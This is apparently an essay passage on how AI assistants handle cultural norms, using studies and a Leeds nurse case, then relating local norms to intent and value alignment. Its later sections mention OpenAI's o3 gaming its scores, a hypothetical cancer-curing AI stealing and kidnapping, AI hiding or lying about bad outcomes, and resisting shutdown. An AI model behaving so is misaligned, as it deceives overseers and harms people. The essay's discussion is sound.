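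On SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with a cultural side, Qwen3.5-4B alone mentioned at least one relevant norm in 52.4% of its answers. This rose to 76.8% with the trained norm-writer and 72.7% with a norm-writer without the special training. When the untrained 4B model wrote the norms for itself, the figure was 75.4%, compared with 57.6% when it was only asked to reason before answering. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore came from making a model state norms that it already knew.

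Two people judged the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. They found a relevant norm in 51% of the answers from the model alone and in 73% of those from the model with the trained norm-writer. An untrained norm-writer given three examples did about as well, at 75%.

The results were worse on questions drawn from CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions from online communities. The model working alone mentioned a relevant norm 81.3% of the time. Adding an untrained norm-writer of either size lowered this by more than 11 points, though the researchers gave a score of zero whenever the norm-writing step failed. With the trained norm-writer, the figure was 81.6%, about the same as the model alone.

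This measure also rewards a model for mentioning a custom whether or not the person wanted to hear about it. Someone who asked about sunscreen may have wanted to know only about sunscreen. Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that users be able to reject a norm or decline advice that relies on it. They supplied only norms, not values, so their work doesn't show whether a model could do as well if it were told what people care about instead.

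### A false norm beats a true belief

Giving a model a false cultural norm can make its advice worse. Arif and colleagues also told their models the country and the opposite of its real norm, for example that people in Thailand generally give direct criticism. The share of advice that matched the real norm fell to 17.6% for Llama, 16.2% for Gemma and 42.9% for Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, this was less than half the share with no information.

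The models retained their knowledge of the real norms when given false ones. Arif and colleagues took the situations in which a model gave the right advice from the country's name alone, and cut the internal connections that carried information from the false norm. Llama's advice then matched the real norm 88.9% of the time instead of 25.5%, and Gemma's 85.7% instead of 17.6%. Cutting the connections helped much less in situations that the models had got wrong from the country's name, as one would expect if they had never learned the norm.

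The models' advice depended most on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt attributed it to "a guide to local customs", the models gave the right advice in only 5% to 7.5% of cases. They did so in 30.5% to 86% of cases when the prompt presented the norm as hearsay, and in 43.2% to 91% when the user added that she had doubts. So these models, including the largest, gave the most weight to claims with an official-sounding source, and an assistant that looks up customs online would find many such claims.

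Training could change this. After training on examples in which the right response was to correct a false norm, the models resisted false norms 85% to 92% of the time, even for countries left out of the training. But they also followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before. The researchers warn that such a model may dismiss someone who describes a real custom of her own community. For example, a Buddhist family that asked for nobody to move the body for eight hours might be told that people in their country don't do this. How a system should weigh a person's account of a custom against what it has read is part of the wider problem of deciding which community's norms apply.

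Training on more correct facts about countries made the models less able to reject a false norm. No training raised any model's score above 79% when the model was given only the country. So on this test too, the models had never learned some norms, and they dropped others that they had learned as soon as the prompt contradicted them.

All three are fairly small models that anyone can download. Researchers need access to a model's internals for this kind of work. The larger systems most people use may resist false norms better.

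### A person's values and her priorities

Supplying the person's own value, taken from what she said about herself, might work better. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected data to check this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in standard value questionnaires, including one that measures Schwartz's ten values. They then chose realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each, and wrote the response they thought right.

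The researchers checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted which of two values she would put first in a real situation. It did so about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The order of values also changed with the subject. On law, rights and social justice, participants put conformity ahead of independence, and on personal life choices they put independence well ahead. A model that received someone's general value profile before interpreting her request would therefore have learned almost nothing about which value she would put first. (The researchers didn't give such profiles to models and measure the advice, so this is an inference.)

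A person's values in the particular case are more useful. A language model used as a judge rated participants' responses as fitting the values they had ranked for that situation 95.3% of the time. But it also rated them as fitting 84.5% of the time after the researchers swapped the top two values, so even the right list of values only loosely determines the response. Participants also sometimes gave the same answer for different reasons. One from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first mainly for the sake of accuracy and the second for public safety and social order.

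The same data are evidence against using a community as a substitute for the person. On the questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within one culture (0.306) was close to the average difference between cultures (0.354). When models played members of these communities, their answers varied less than real people's did. The models' answers were closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older adults, and closer to what people thought their community expected than to what those people valued themselves. A model simulating a Singaporean matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

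None of the four cultures is obscure, so Yao and colleagues' study doesn't directly show how models handle requests from people whose cultures barely appear in the training data. It would be surprising if models described such communities in more varied ways when the data contained less about them.

### Can surveys measure a model's culture?

Much of the earlier research gave models the questionnaires that social scientists use on people. In an influential 2024 study, Tao and colleagues compared GPT models' answers with national survey results. Telling a model to answer as someone from a given country brought its answers closer to the survey results for some countries, but for others it did not help or moved them further away.

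*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), a later study, reports that models describe different countries as very similar, placing them near the middle of almost every scale, and that these descriptions differ markedly from the survey data. This makes even the models' successes harder to interpret, because a country whose people really are near the middle will look well represented by accident.

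Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned whether a model's survey answers reflect stable views. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the typical difference between countries (the standard deviation) was 0.114. Changing only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than that. A model whose answers seem closest to one country's might therefore seem closest to another's if the options were listed in reverse order.

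A model's resemblance to a country on some cultural dimensions didn't predict its resemblance on others. Even carefully optimised instructions to take on a country's perspective produced erratic answers unlike any human pattern. Restricting the possible answers can also make a model seem to have a preference. An earlier study made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, but its main findings didn't hold up when Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent.

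These criticisms undermine claims about which culture's values a model "has". They matter less for the experiments on advice and taarof, which tested how a model responds to a situation. In those experiments, the researchers kept the format the same while changing the information available to the model. Small changes in wording still had large effects, as the results with false norms showed.

Those experiments have a different weakness. They rely on a written norm to decide what counts as a good answer, and usually on another language model to apply it. The model judges agreed with human markers 94% of the time in the taarof study and about 86% of the time in Arif and colleagues' study, but less than two-thirds of the time on the health questions. Zhang and colleagues add that matching a reference norm doesn't show that advice suits a particular person. The patients in the health study were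 simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they wanted the advice to take their customs into account.

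## Deciding which community's norms apply to a person

A real patient, unlike a simulated one, could say which customs she wanted the advice to respect. But people belong to more than one community, so she might have several sets of customs to choose from, and her communities might have different expectations for the same sentence.

### The nurse's letter

In an invented case, a nurse from the Philippines works on a hospital ward in Leeds. She grew up as one of Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian group whose members don't celebrate birthdays. Her manager, Helen, has invited the whole ward to her fiftieth birthday party. The nurse asks an AI assistant for a short note saying that she can't come on Saturday.

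The assistant knows who is writing to whom and what the answer is, but not whether the note should wish Helen a happy birthday, give a reason or apologise at length. Each of the nurse's communities has a different default.

| Community | What its members would expect of the note |
|---|---|
| Her religion | No birthday wishes and no present, though an offer of coffee another day is fine |
| Her profession | Something brief and even-handed, since Helen writes the rota, with religion kept out of it |
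| Her host country | Thanks, "Happy birthday" and a vague excuse |
| Her family | A long apology, because one doesn't flatly refuse a superior, and a tray of food for the party |

These defaults conflict. British people would expect birthday wishes, which Jehovah's Witnesses avoid. Her mother would send food, which many Witnesses would count as joining in the celebration. A manager who writes the rota would know that the usual excuse of working that night was false.

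Ranking the communities wouldn't solve the problem, because she may not follow any one of them on every point. She might agree with other Witnesses about the wishes, with the British about length, and with her mother that refusing a boss calls for a proper apology. The assistant therefore needs a default for each point that the request leaves open.

### Treating her as the majority

The assistant's most likely mistake is to write "Happy birthday! So sorry to miss it", as nearly everyone in Leeds would. Working out that she is Filipino might not help, because about four in five Filipinos are Catholic and most of them would happily send birthday wishes.

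She can fix the note by deleting two words, but the same mistake would recur on every colleague's birthday. Suppose the assistant writes such notes for 500 nurses, and she is the only Witness. Birthday wishes suit the other 499, so the default is right for 99.8% of the nurses, and anyone who checked only the assistant's average score would miss the problem. If the assistant sends notes without showing them to her first, it also makes her say something she thinks is wrong.

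### Treating her as a stereotype

Now suppose the assistant knows the nurse's religion because she once asked it for directions to a Kingdom Hall, where Jehovah's Witnesses worship. It writes that as a Witness she doesn't celebrate birthdays, but that she wishes Helen well. Some Witnesses would be glad to send this. But the nurse may never have told anyone at work about her religion, or her reason may just be that she is going to Cardiff on Saturday.

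She may also have stopped believing two years ago. In that case she might want to wish Helen a happy birthday and be staying away only because her parents would see the photographs.

Any default based on a group suits members who conform better than members who don't. A wrong default harms dissenters in a minority more, because correcting it can mean revealing their doubts. The nurse would have to tell hers to an assistant that may store them. Jehovah's Witnesses often limit contact with people who have formally left, including relatives, so she could lose contact with her family if the wrong person found out. An English nurse who merely dislikes birthdays takes no such risk. The assistant's training data probably also covers many kinds of English people, while the Witnesses it describes mostly follow the official teaching.

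Models seem prone to this mistake, since the ones Yao and colleagues tested portrayed the members of a culture as too alike and too conventional. They probably portray a small religious minority even more narrowly.

Sometimes a note can avoid both errors. "Thank you so much for inviting me. I'm sorry I can't be there on Saturday, and I hope you have a lovely evening" contains no birthday wishes and reveals nothing about the nurse's religion. Helen is unlikely to notice the omission, and the nurse can add the wishes if she wants them. The note is a cautious default, like wrapping a Hindu's body in a plain sheet until the relatives arrive. It isn't neutral to everyone, since the nurse's mother would find it curt. Some decisions, such as burial or cremation, have no neutral option.

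### Inferring from language or location

An assistant could try to infer which defaults apply from where the user is and what language she writes in. In *Position*, a workshop paper about which human values AI should adopt, Kazeev and Phan (2026) give the example of a user who asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without saying where. The model has to assume some country's law, and it may assume American law because many tests of models' legal skills are specific to the United States. Kazeev and Phan say this default is an accident of training and testing and shouldn't be treated as neutral. They suggest inferring the country from the location of the user's internet connection, the conversation so far or the language of the question, or, best of all, asking the user.

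A person's location is a fairly good guide to the rules for a contract, because the law usually depends on the place. But a nurse in Leeds may be asking about an agreement she signed with a recruitment agency in Manila. Location is also good evidence of which emergency number to give, but poor evidence of religion, which people take with them when they move.

Language has a similar weakness, because members of a small religious minority usually speak the same language as the majority around them. If the nurse wrote in Tagalog, the assistant would have more reason to think she was Catholic. Subtler clues may not help much either, since the models in the health study gained little from conversations full of hints about a patient's customs.

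Bravansky and colleagues doubt that researchers can align a model with a culture using a fixed set of survey values. They cite research showing that people act on the same value differently in different settings, and that their attitudes to AI depend on what it is used for. For example, marginalised communities sometimes trust medical AI more than one would expect. Bravansky and colleagues recommend asking people which values matter for a particular system and letting users shape how it interacts with them. That seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test whether it works.

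### Asking and remembering

Kazeev and Phan prefer that the assistant ask the person, but this works only if it knows which question matters. The wording matters too. "Are you religious?" makes the nurse explain herself, and asking only people with foreign names would be insulting. "Is there anything you'd like me to mention or leave out?" lets her rule out birthday wishes without saying why.

If the assistant remembers her answer, it needn't ask again. OpenAI added a section on this subject when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, describes several of the examples. In one, a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and it should mention only dietary restrictions. In another,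 a user wants to invite his friend Leo, who recently stopped drinking, to a birthday outing, and ChatGPT should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety. By the same reasoning, the assistant could leave out the nurse's birthday wishes without telling Helen why.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who once described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give her both sides' arguments unless she has asked for a partisan account, because being a Democrat doesn't imply wanting one-sided news. It may use what it knows about Leo because his sobriety clearly affects where he would enjoy himself. The nurse's religion is an intermediate case, since it clearly matters for birthday wishes if she still practises it, but very little if she doesn't.

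Remembering what a person has asked for is probably more useful than remembering what she is, given how poorly general questionnaires predict people's priorities in real situations. If the nurse deleted "Happy birthday" from a card to another colleague last month, that is a better guide to this note than her religion. (She may have disliked the colleague, of course.)

A remembered preference can also go out of date or apply more narrowly than it seems. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check with her and order it if she confirms. If she asks for cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't question her.

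### Letting communities set their own defaults

Outsiders will get some of a community's customs wrong, so the community could write its own defaults. A group of Jehovah's Witnesses, for instance, could explain whether "I hope you have a lovely evening" is acceptable in a note about a birthday party. Leibo and colleagues similarly favour many systems fitted to different settings over one that has to suit everybody.

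OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more modest effort, a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't, but OpenAI still writes the rules. The survey was also too small to help most minorities. Jehovah's Witnesses are roughly one in 900 of the world's population, so a representative sample of 1,000 people would include about one.

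A bigger survey wouldn't settle who speaks for a community. If the elders of the nurse's congregation wrote its defaults, the defaults would accurately describe the official teaching. They would still be wrong for her if she had stopped believing, and they would now have the congregation's authority behind them. It would be better if users could choose a community's defaults themselves and drop them privately, so that dissenters could opt out and everyone else could still benefit from what insiders know.

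### Norms a system should not act on

The requests so far have carried little risk for anyone outside the conversation. Suppose the nurse next asks for a letter to her cousin, who works in the hospital's personnel office, asking the cousin to move her brother's job application to the top of the pile. Her family may regard this as an ordinary duty, but it would put the other applicants at a disadvantage.

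Kazeev and Phan argue that AI should not simply adopt people's preferences, even when a whole society shares them. They propose a "floor" that no local norm can override. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful, even when breaking these limits would make it more useful. If no helpful answer meets these limits, the system should refuse, because refusing always satisfies them. For example, a model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. It also may not exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if the exaggeration would persuade a patient to keep taking it.

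Above the floor, they want AI to adapt to the people it serves. They distinguish three tiers.

| Tier | Examples from Kazeev and Phan | In the nurse's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface conventions | Language, formality, date format, religious holidays, diet | How formal the note is, and whether it mentions the birthday |
| Legitimate trade-offs | Individualism or collectivism, direct or indirect speech | How much weight to give her own plans against a superior's feelings |
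| Below the floor | Treating bribery as acceptable because it is normal locally | Asking her cousin to favour her brother |

A value belongs in the middle tier if no external benchmark shows either side of a disagreement about it to be plainly right and acting on either side is compatible with the floor. Kazeev and Phan say most everyday disagreements are of this kind. They count adapting to the user's values in these cases as part of competence, since career advice is bad if it assumes a collectivist user is an individualist.

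A false excuse is harder to classify. Many British people would regard "I'm working that night" as good manners, a surface convention. But going by the made-up testimonial, an assistant that invented the shift would fall below the floor, even though the nurse would be the one telling Helen. OpenAI seems to agree about invented excuses, at least when money is involved. In another example that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

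People who draw up such tiers can also easily build in their own customs. Kazeev and Phan would let models follow local conventions on dates and diet but not on imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably joking, but for an American, asking for an oven temperature in Fahrenheit is no stranger than asking for a date in the American format.

Their evidence that many popular values fall below the floor is uneven. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. In another survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribes or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these people were describing what happens, and many may resent it. Their answers don't show approval, just as the grain buyer's putting up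 with late deliveries didn't show agreement to them. The figures on physical punishment are more convincing because they include a question about belief. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think it is necessary for bringing up a child properly.

### Is the floor itself a local norm?

Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness are post-Enlightenment Western values that they have mistaken for neutral ones. They concede that any defence of these minimum standards belongs to some tradition. But they reply that each standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the speaker believes, and lawfulness against whether authorities apply rules predictably. Views about gender roles have no such check, so a developer who wanted a model to reflect them would have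 to go by how many people hold each view.

The reply works best for accuracy, since a Jehovah's Witness and a Catholic can look up the same bus timetable. It works less well for honesty, because checking whether a statement is honest doesn't settle how much honesty should count against kindness. People who invent excuses out of politeness, for example, already know the excuses are false.

Kazeev and Phan's standard of lawfulness doesn't exclude some of the norms they cite to show that AI needs a floor. They note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity and that over 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children at home. A government could apply either law predictably and to everyone alike, and Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate issue. Their standard of competence might exclude these norms, since they also cite evidence that physical punishment harms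 children's development. But they accept that choosing which outcome to measure can be a legitimate trade-off between values.

They also defend the floor by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest dealing and predictable rules. If so, people could have good reason to accept the floor without sharing any ultimate values. This seems a firmer basis than the existence of benchmarks, though it is weaker for anyone who does better without these conditions, as the nurse's brother might in a hospital where connections count.

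### Understanding, applying and endorsing a norm

An assistant that *understands* the norm about family favours knows that the nurse's brother expects her help and that refusing could cause a quarrel. If it *applies* the norm by default, it adds the request for special treatment to the letter without being asked. If it *endorses* the norm, it treats helping him this way as right.

Understanding a norm is nearly always useful, even if nobody should act on it. Suppose another user asks for a message to her father explaining why she got home late. An assistant that didn't know that some families punish daughters for being alone with men might mention the male colleague who drove her home. Kazeev and Phan object to using harmful norms as a guide to action, but a model can know about these norms without acting on them.

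An assistant can also follow a norm without endorsing it. When it leaves out the birthday wishes, it takes no position on birthdays, like the atheist funeral director who follows an Orthodox family's rules. It needs more caution when following the norm could harm other people. Leaving Helen's birthday out of the note does her no harm, but a stranger may lose a job if the cousin moves the brother's application.

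Refusing everything that a developer wouldn't endorse would go too far the other way. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An assistant could still help the nurse ask her cousin what vacancies there are and how to apply.

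### What the developers have written down

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI has organised the new Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

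OpenAI also removed most of its detailed instructions on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language report, explains that OpenAI did this because the way a model replies should suit the user's language, culture and individual preferences. The model infers those preferences from the user's feedback and context. For example, when it helps someone compare job offers, it may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. For the nurse, the assistant could write the neutral note and tell her that it left out a reason and any birthday wishes, in case she wanted either.

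In the Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as her decision. This favours the individual over her community, since an assistant that assumed the nurse must want what Witnesses want would be deciding for her.

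The word "relevant" doesn't fully settle whose norms apply, because all four of the nurse's communities have relevant norms. OpenAI's "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, but her mother and the people of Leeds haven't given the assistant any instructions. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That seems fair, since hardly anyone would want ChatGPT to announce a pregnancy to the user's colleagues.

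Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic relies largely on the model's judgment about standards that a user leaves unstated. It wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to act in ways that people of many traditions and worldviews would welcome. In one example, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. Claude should consider whether the business cared mainly about formality and hadn't thought of French speakers, or wanted English regardless. If the context doesn't settle it, Claude might reply formally in both languages. Using both languages covers both possibilities, much as the neutral note does, but the assistant can't both include and omit Helen's birthday wishes.

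These documents describe the developers' aims. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, Infobae reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, although those models are now old.

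## What the answer means for how hard intent alignment is

A model that breaks its developer's published rules may not have learned what they require in that case, or it may have learned this and still not complied. The difference matters because many alignment researchers hope it is easier to make an AI system try to do what one person wants than to give it good values of its own.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on an alignment theory website that Yudkowsky contributed to, applies this hope to very capable systems. The AI it describes takes limited orders, such as curing cancer, carries them out and stops. Its designers would have to convey what counts as curing cancer safely, which might be simpler than conveying everything that matters. Even so, the page describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

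Herd expects a larger gain. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, he argues that an approximate understanding is good enough for an AI that follows instructions, because the user can correct it, but not for one that acts alone on an idea of what is good.

The hope fails if an AI needs the values that designers wanted to do without just to interpret one person's request. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a passage from the 2017 research agenda of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, that suggests it does. An AI with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources, fill the countryside with robotic laboratories and kidnap people to test drugs on. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", and the agenda describes that goal as "rooted in cultural context and shared human knowledge". The phrase covers both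 local norms and universal values without distinguishing their roles.

How much harder this makes intent alignment depends on whether the system must know those values, care about them, or receive them in writing from its designers.

### One client and ten communities

A toy calculation shows why it matters whether values are universal or local. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how to divide a person's background into units. Suppose interpreting requests from any one community takes 60 units of background, 40 of which are the same in every community.

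A system that serves one Orthodox Jewish client needs 60 units of knowledge, whether we call 40 of them human and 20 Orthodox Jewish or call all 60 Orthodox Jewish. So for a single principal, the dispute doesn't change how much the system needs to know.

The split between common and local knowledge starts to matter when the system serves other people. If it learns ten communities separately, it must learn 10 × 60 = 600 units. If it learns the common part once, it needs only 40 + 10 × 20 = 240. An eleventh community would add 60 units if learned separately, but only 20 if the system already knows the common part. The dispute is about how far knowledge of one client's background carries over to the next.

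But overlaps like those between the woman and her ten acquaintances could produce the same saving without a universal core. If the units were numbered, the first community might rely on units 1 to 60, the second on 21 to 80, the third on 41 to 100, and so on in steps of 20. Each community would share 40 units with the next, and the ten communities would use 240 units in total, as before, even though the first and fourth would share none.

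The two arrangements differ in who benefits. With a common core, a system that knows only the first community can learn any other with 20 units. In the chain, it needs 20 for the second, 40 for the third and 60 for the fourth. The chain would therefore benefit communities that resemble well-documented ones, which may be why models handled Persian customs about gifts better than other kinds of taarof. Communities unlike any the model knows would gain nothing from what it has already learned.

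The count also treats every unit as equally hard to learn, which is surely wrong. People everywhere write about grief and illness, but the 20 local units of a small community may appear in only a few pamphlets, or nowhere, so learning the last third of the background could take most of the effort.

### Why local norms aren't the easy part

A system could follow local norms without anyone having to settle what is good, but it couldn't look them all up, because many are implicit, like how close to stand to someone. Where examples exist, it can learn these norms from them, but its designers can't check the result against a written rule.

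The number of norms also grows with the number of settings. Leibo and colleagues point out that a writing assistant for fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten, and that a chatbot in a game for adults should behave differently from one in a game for everyone. They are most concerned with the "long tail" of unusual situations. Each of these is rare, but together they make up a large part of social life, and there are too many for anyone to write a rule for each.

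Norms also change. The Catholic Church forbade cremation until 1963, so a funeral director who relied on an older handbook would turn away Catholic families who now have the Church's permission. According to Leibo and colleagues, no individual can change what is appropriate among strangers, though people acting together can. Among friends, one person can change a good deal, for example by earning more trust. A system would have to keep up with both kinds of change.

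One advantage of local norms over universal values is that somebody can check them. A member of the congregation can say in a minute whether the bearers may wear gloves, but nobody is in a comparable position to say whether an answer reflects humanity's values. Although an outsider may have trouble collecting a community's norms, he can find out fairly easily when he has one wrong.

Knowing more about the individual also carries a risk. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* expects a system that understands people to need fewer rounds of questions, but warns that accurate psychological models of its users could make it easier for the system to deceive them if something else goes wrong. Another Arbital proposal is a "behaviorist" AI, which would know a great deal about materials and almost nothing about minds. Such a system might design a better coffin but would be very bad at talking with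 the daughter on the phone. Customs may offer a compromise, since a system can follow a guide to Orthodox funerals without a detailed model of any one mourner's mind.

### Pointing at what a model has already learned

The 2017 MIRI agenda rejected the idea that designers must write human values into a machine by hand, as they once expected to. Nobody can write a rule that recognises cats in photographs, it observed, but a system can learn to recognise them, and could learn people's intentions in the same way. Language models have since learned a great deal about those intentions, so designers may only need to specify which part of that knowledge a model should act on.

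Barnett bases his case on the difference between an AI that understands human values and a standard that people can consult to learn roughly how good any outcome is. Designers need the standard, because an AI might understand that an outcome is terrible and still lie about it or keep quiet. Barnett says MIRI researchers had expected such a standard to be hard to build, quite apart from the difficulty of making an AI care about it. But in 2023 GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what he meant. He concludes that designers could soon ask a model whether an outcome is bad and use its answers as the standard.

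Barnett guesses that MIRI researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before they matched humans in general ability, when it would be too late to use that understanding to make them safe. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who concedes that neither of them expected models as fluent as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

Pointing to values is attractive because it can be much shorter than describing them. "Follow the rabbi's advice" is shorter than a description of everything the rabbi knows. An Arbital page that Barnett quotes states formally that a rule for working out someone's values from evidence may be far simpler than a full description of those values. As of 2017, critics had quickly found fatal flaws in every formal proposal for such a rule, but designers can now point to values informally, in English. Herd suggests putting a language model's rough understanding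 of instructions into an agent's "goal slot", the component that holds what the agent is working towards.

In the toy count, the designers of such an agent write one sentence and the model supplies the 240 units. This removes most of the work of specifying values, whether they are universal or local. But the model must still have learned just as many units, and no sentence can point it to a custom it hasn't learned.

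Barnett's standard of success also works better for shared values than for local ones. He counts the problem as adequately solved if a model judges outcomes about as well as an average human, which would be enough to rule out kidnapping people for drug trials. But the average human knows nothing about taarof, and averaging people's views on burial and cremation would not show which one a particular family wants.

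A designer could be more precise and ask the model for whatever *this family* would regard as proper. The model then has to work out which family it is dealing with, and without help models tend to fall back on the customs of the countries most represented in their training data. This instruction saves designers from writing down the norms, but somebody still has to identify the right community, which can be awkward when a person belongs to several, like the Leeds nurse with four.

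### Knowing without caring

None of this makes a system want to do what it knows people want, as Yudkowsky stressed in his 2024 note. Learning the purpose behind one's own design is no reason to adopt it. The MIRI agenda illustrates this with people, who have discovered that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still happily use contraceptives.

Barnett accepts this, and says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values. In what he calls a rough caricature of MIRI's view, getting an AI to aim at any chosen target is 99% of the problem and choosing the right target is the other 1%. If that were even roughly true, the dispute between universal and local values would concern a small part of the difficulty. In the comments on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky said he thought it much easier to build a safe system that takes orders than one that decides for itself what is good,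 but he left some probability that nearly all the difficulty lies in problems common to both.

The comparison with contraceptives has a weak point. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that natural selection couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genes. Language models, however, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, before developers try to shape how they behave. Carlsmith grants that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks learning the concept so early makes the motive more likely. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show that any particular model has the motive. For example, OpenAI's o3 used tricks to raise its scores and later told METR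 that users wouldn't want them.

An intent-aligned system might need to care about only one thing, what somebody else wants. Herd describes such a goal as a "pointer to someone else's goals". He says no human being is like this, but that we can coherently imagine a mind that is. Such a system would resemble the funeral director who cares only about pleasing his client. It would use everything else it knew to work out how to do what she means.

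The goal of doing what the principal means doesn't get longer as a system serves more communities. A system that served ten would need up to 600 units of knowledge but still only one motive. So intent alignment takes the same amount of caring whether or not human values are universal. That motive could still be hard to instil, because trainers reward what they can see, and while its principal is watching, a system that wants her approval looks much like one that wants to do what she means.

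Value alignment requires far more. An AI that acts for humanity's good without taking instructions has to care about each part of that good, or about something that reliably includes every part. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a few humanlike drives would not be enough. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans in its own way might similarly keep humanity but alter it to suit itself.

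Carlsmith accepts that this would be disastrous in a system that pursued its own long-term aims as hard as it could. But he thinks a system can follow instructions safely with much stranger motives, because safety depends mainly on whether it refuses to do things like resist shutdown, not on whether it wants the same future as people do. He compares this with software that sorts pictures of cats, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though doctored images that wouldn't fool a person will fool it. He also concedes that the less human a system's motives are, the harder it is to predict what they will lead to in situations unlike its training, and he calls relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people "extremely dangerous". His argument gives intent alignment more room for error, but not in entirely new circumstances.

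### Plans that no community has a norm for

The view that local norms are enough also has the most trouble with new circumstances. A community's norms grow out of what its members have done and what others thought of it. A very capable system might carry out a request in a way that nobody had been able to try, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, a chimpanzee wouldn't think of detonating a nuclear weapon. No community would have a norm for that method, yet the person who made the request might be horrified by it and could fairly say that she hadn't meant that. Something other than an existing norm must rule the method out, and the obvious candidate is the purpose the norms serve.

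A defender of local norms can answer part of this. Norms cover results as well as methods, so a rule against killing people forbids ways of killing them that nobody has invented yet. The Outcome Pump used a new method to get a woman out of a burning building, but existing norms already forbid causing her death. Every community already forbids two of the three methods in the MIRI cancer example, theft and kidnapping. The third, covering the countryside in robotic laboratories, comes close to being a new kind of wrong, but people who live near factories have norms about that too. The argument needs a case in which the result is new as well as the method.

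Suppose a daughter asks a hospital's AI system to look after her father's body until the family can get there, and the system has invented a gas that preserves a body for months without anyone touching it. If she is a Buddhist whose tradition leaves the dead undisturbed for days, the gas may be what she would want. If she is an Orthodox Jew, it depends on why her community buries people so quickly. If the only reason were decay, the gas would let the funeral wait for cousins from abroad. If leaving the dead unburied dishonours them, the body still needs to be buried quickly, and the system should help arrange that with the cemetery.

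The argument is right that the system has to work from the purpose of the rule, since no guide mentions such a gas, but it doesn't follow that the purpose is universal. Both daughters want their father treated with respect, but the considerations that would settle the matter are specific to each tradition.

Communities can disagree about how an old purpose applies to something new. In 2020, when pandemic restrictions kept mourners at home, rabbis from different movements disagreed about whether ten people on a video call counted as the quorum for the mourner's prayer. They disagreed even though they knew the rule's purposes far better than any machine does. A system that had worked out its own answer in advance would have been wrong for some congregations, and it would have made a decision that belonged to them.

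Shared values give a system more guidance when the stakes are higher. A plan that would poison the air or collapse the food supply threatens things nearly everyone wants, whatever form the plan takes, and a system can recognise the threat without knowing any customs. So the argument from unprecedented plans gives some support to relying on universal values, mostly for preventing catastrophes. For decisions like the one about the gas, it shows that the system needs a deeper understanding of particular communities.

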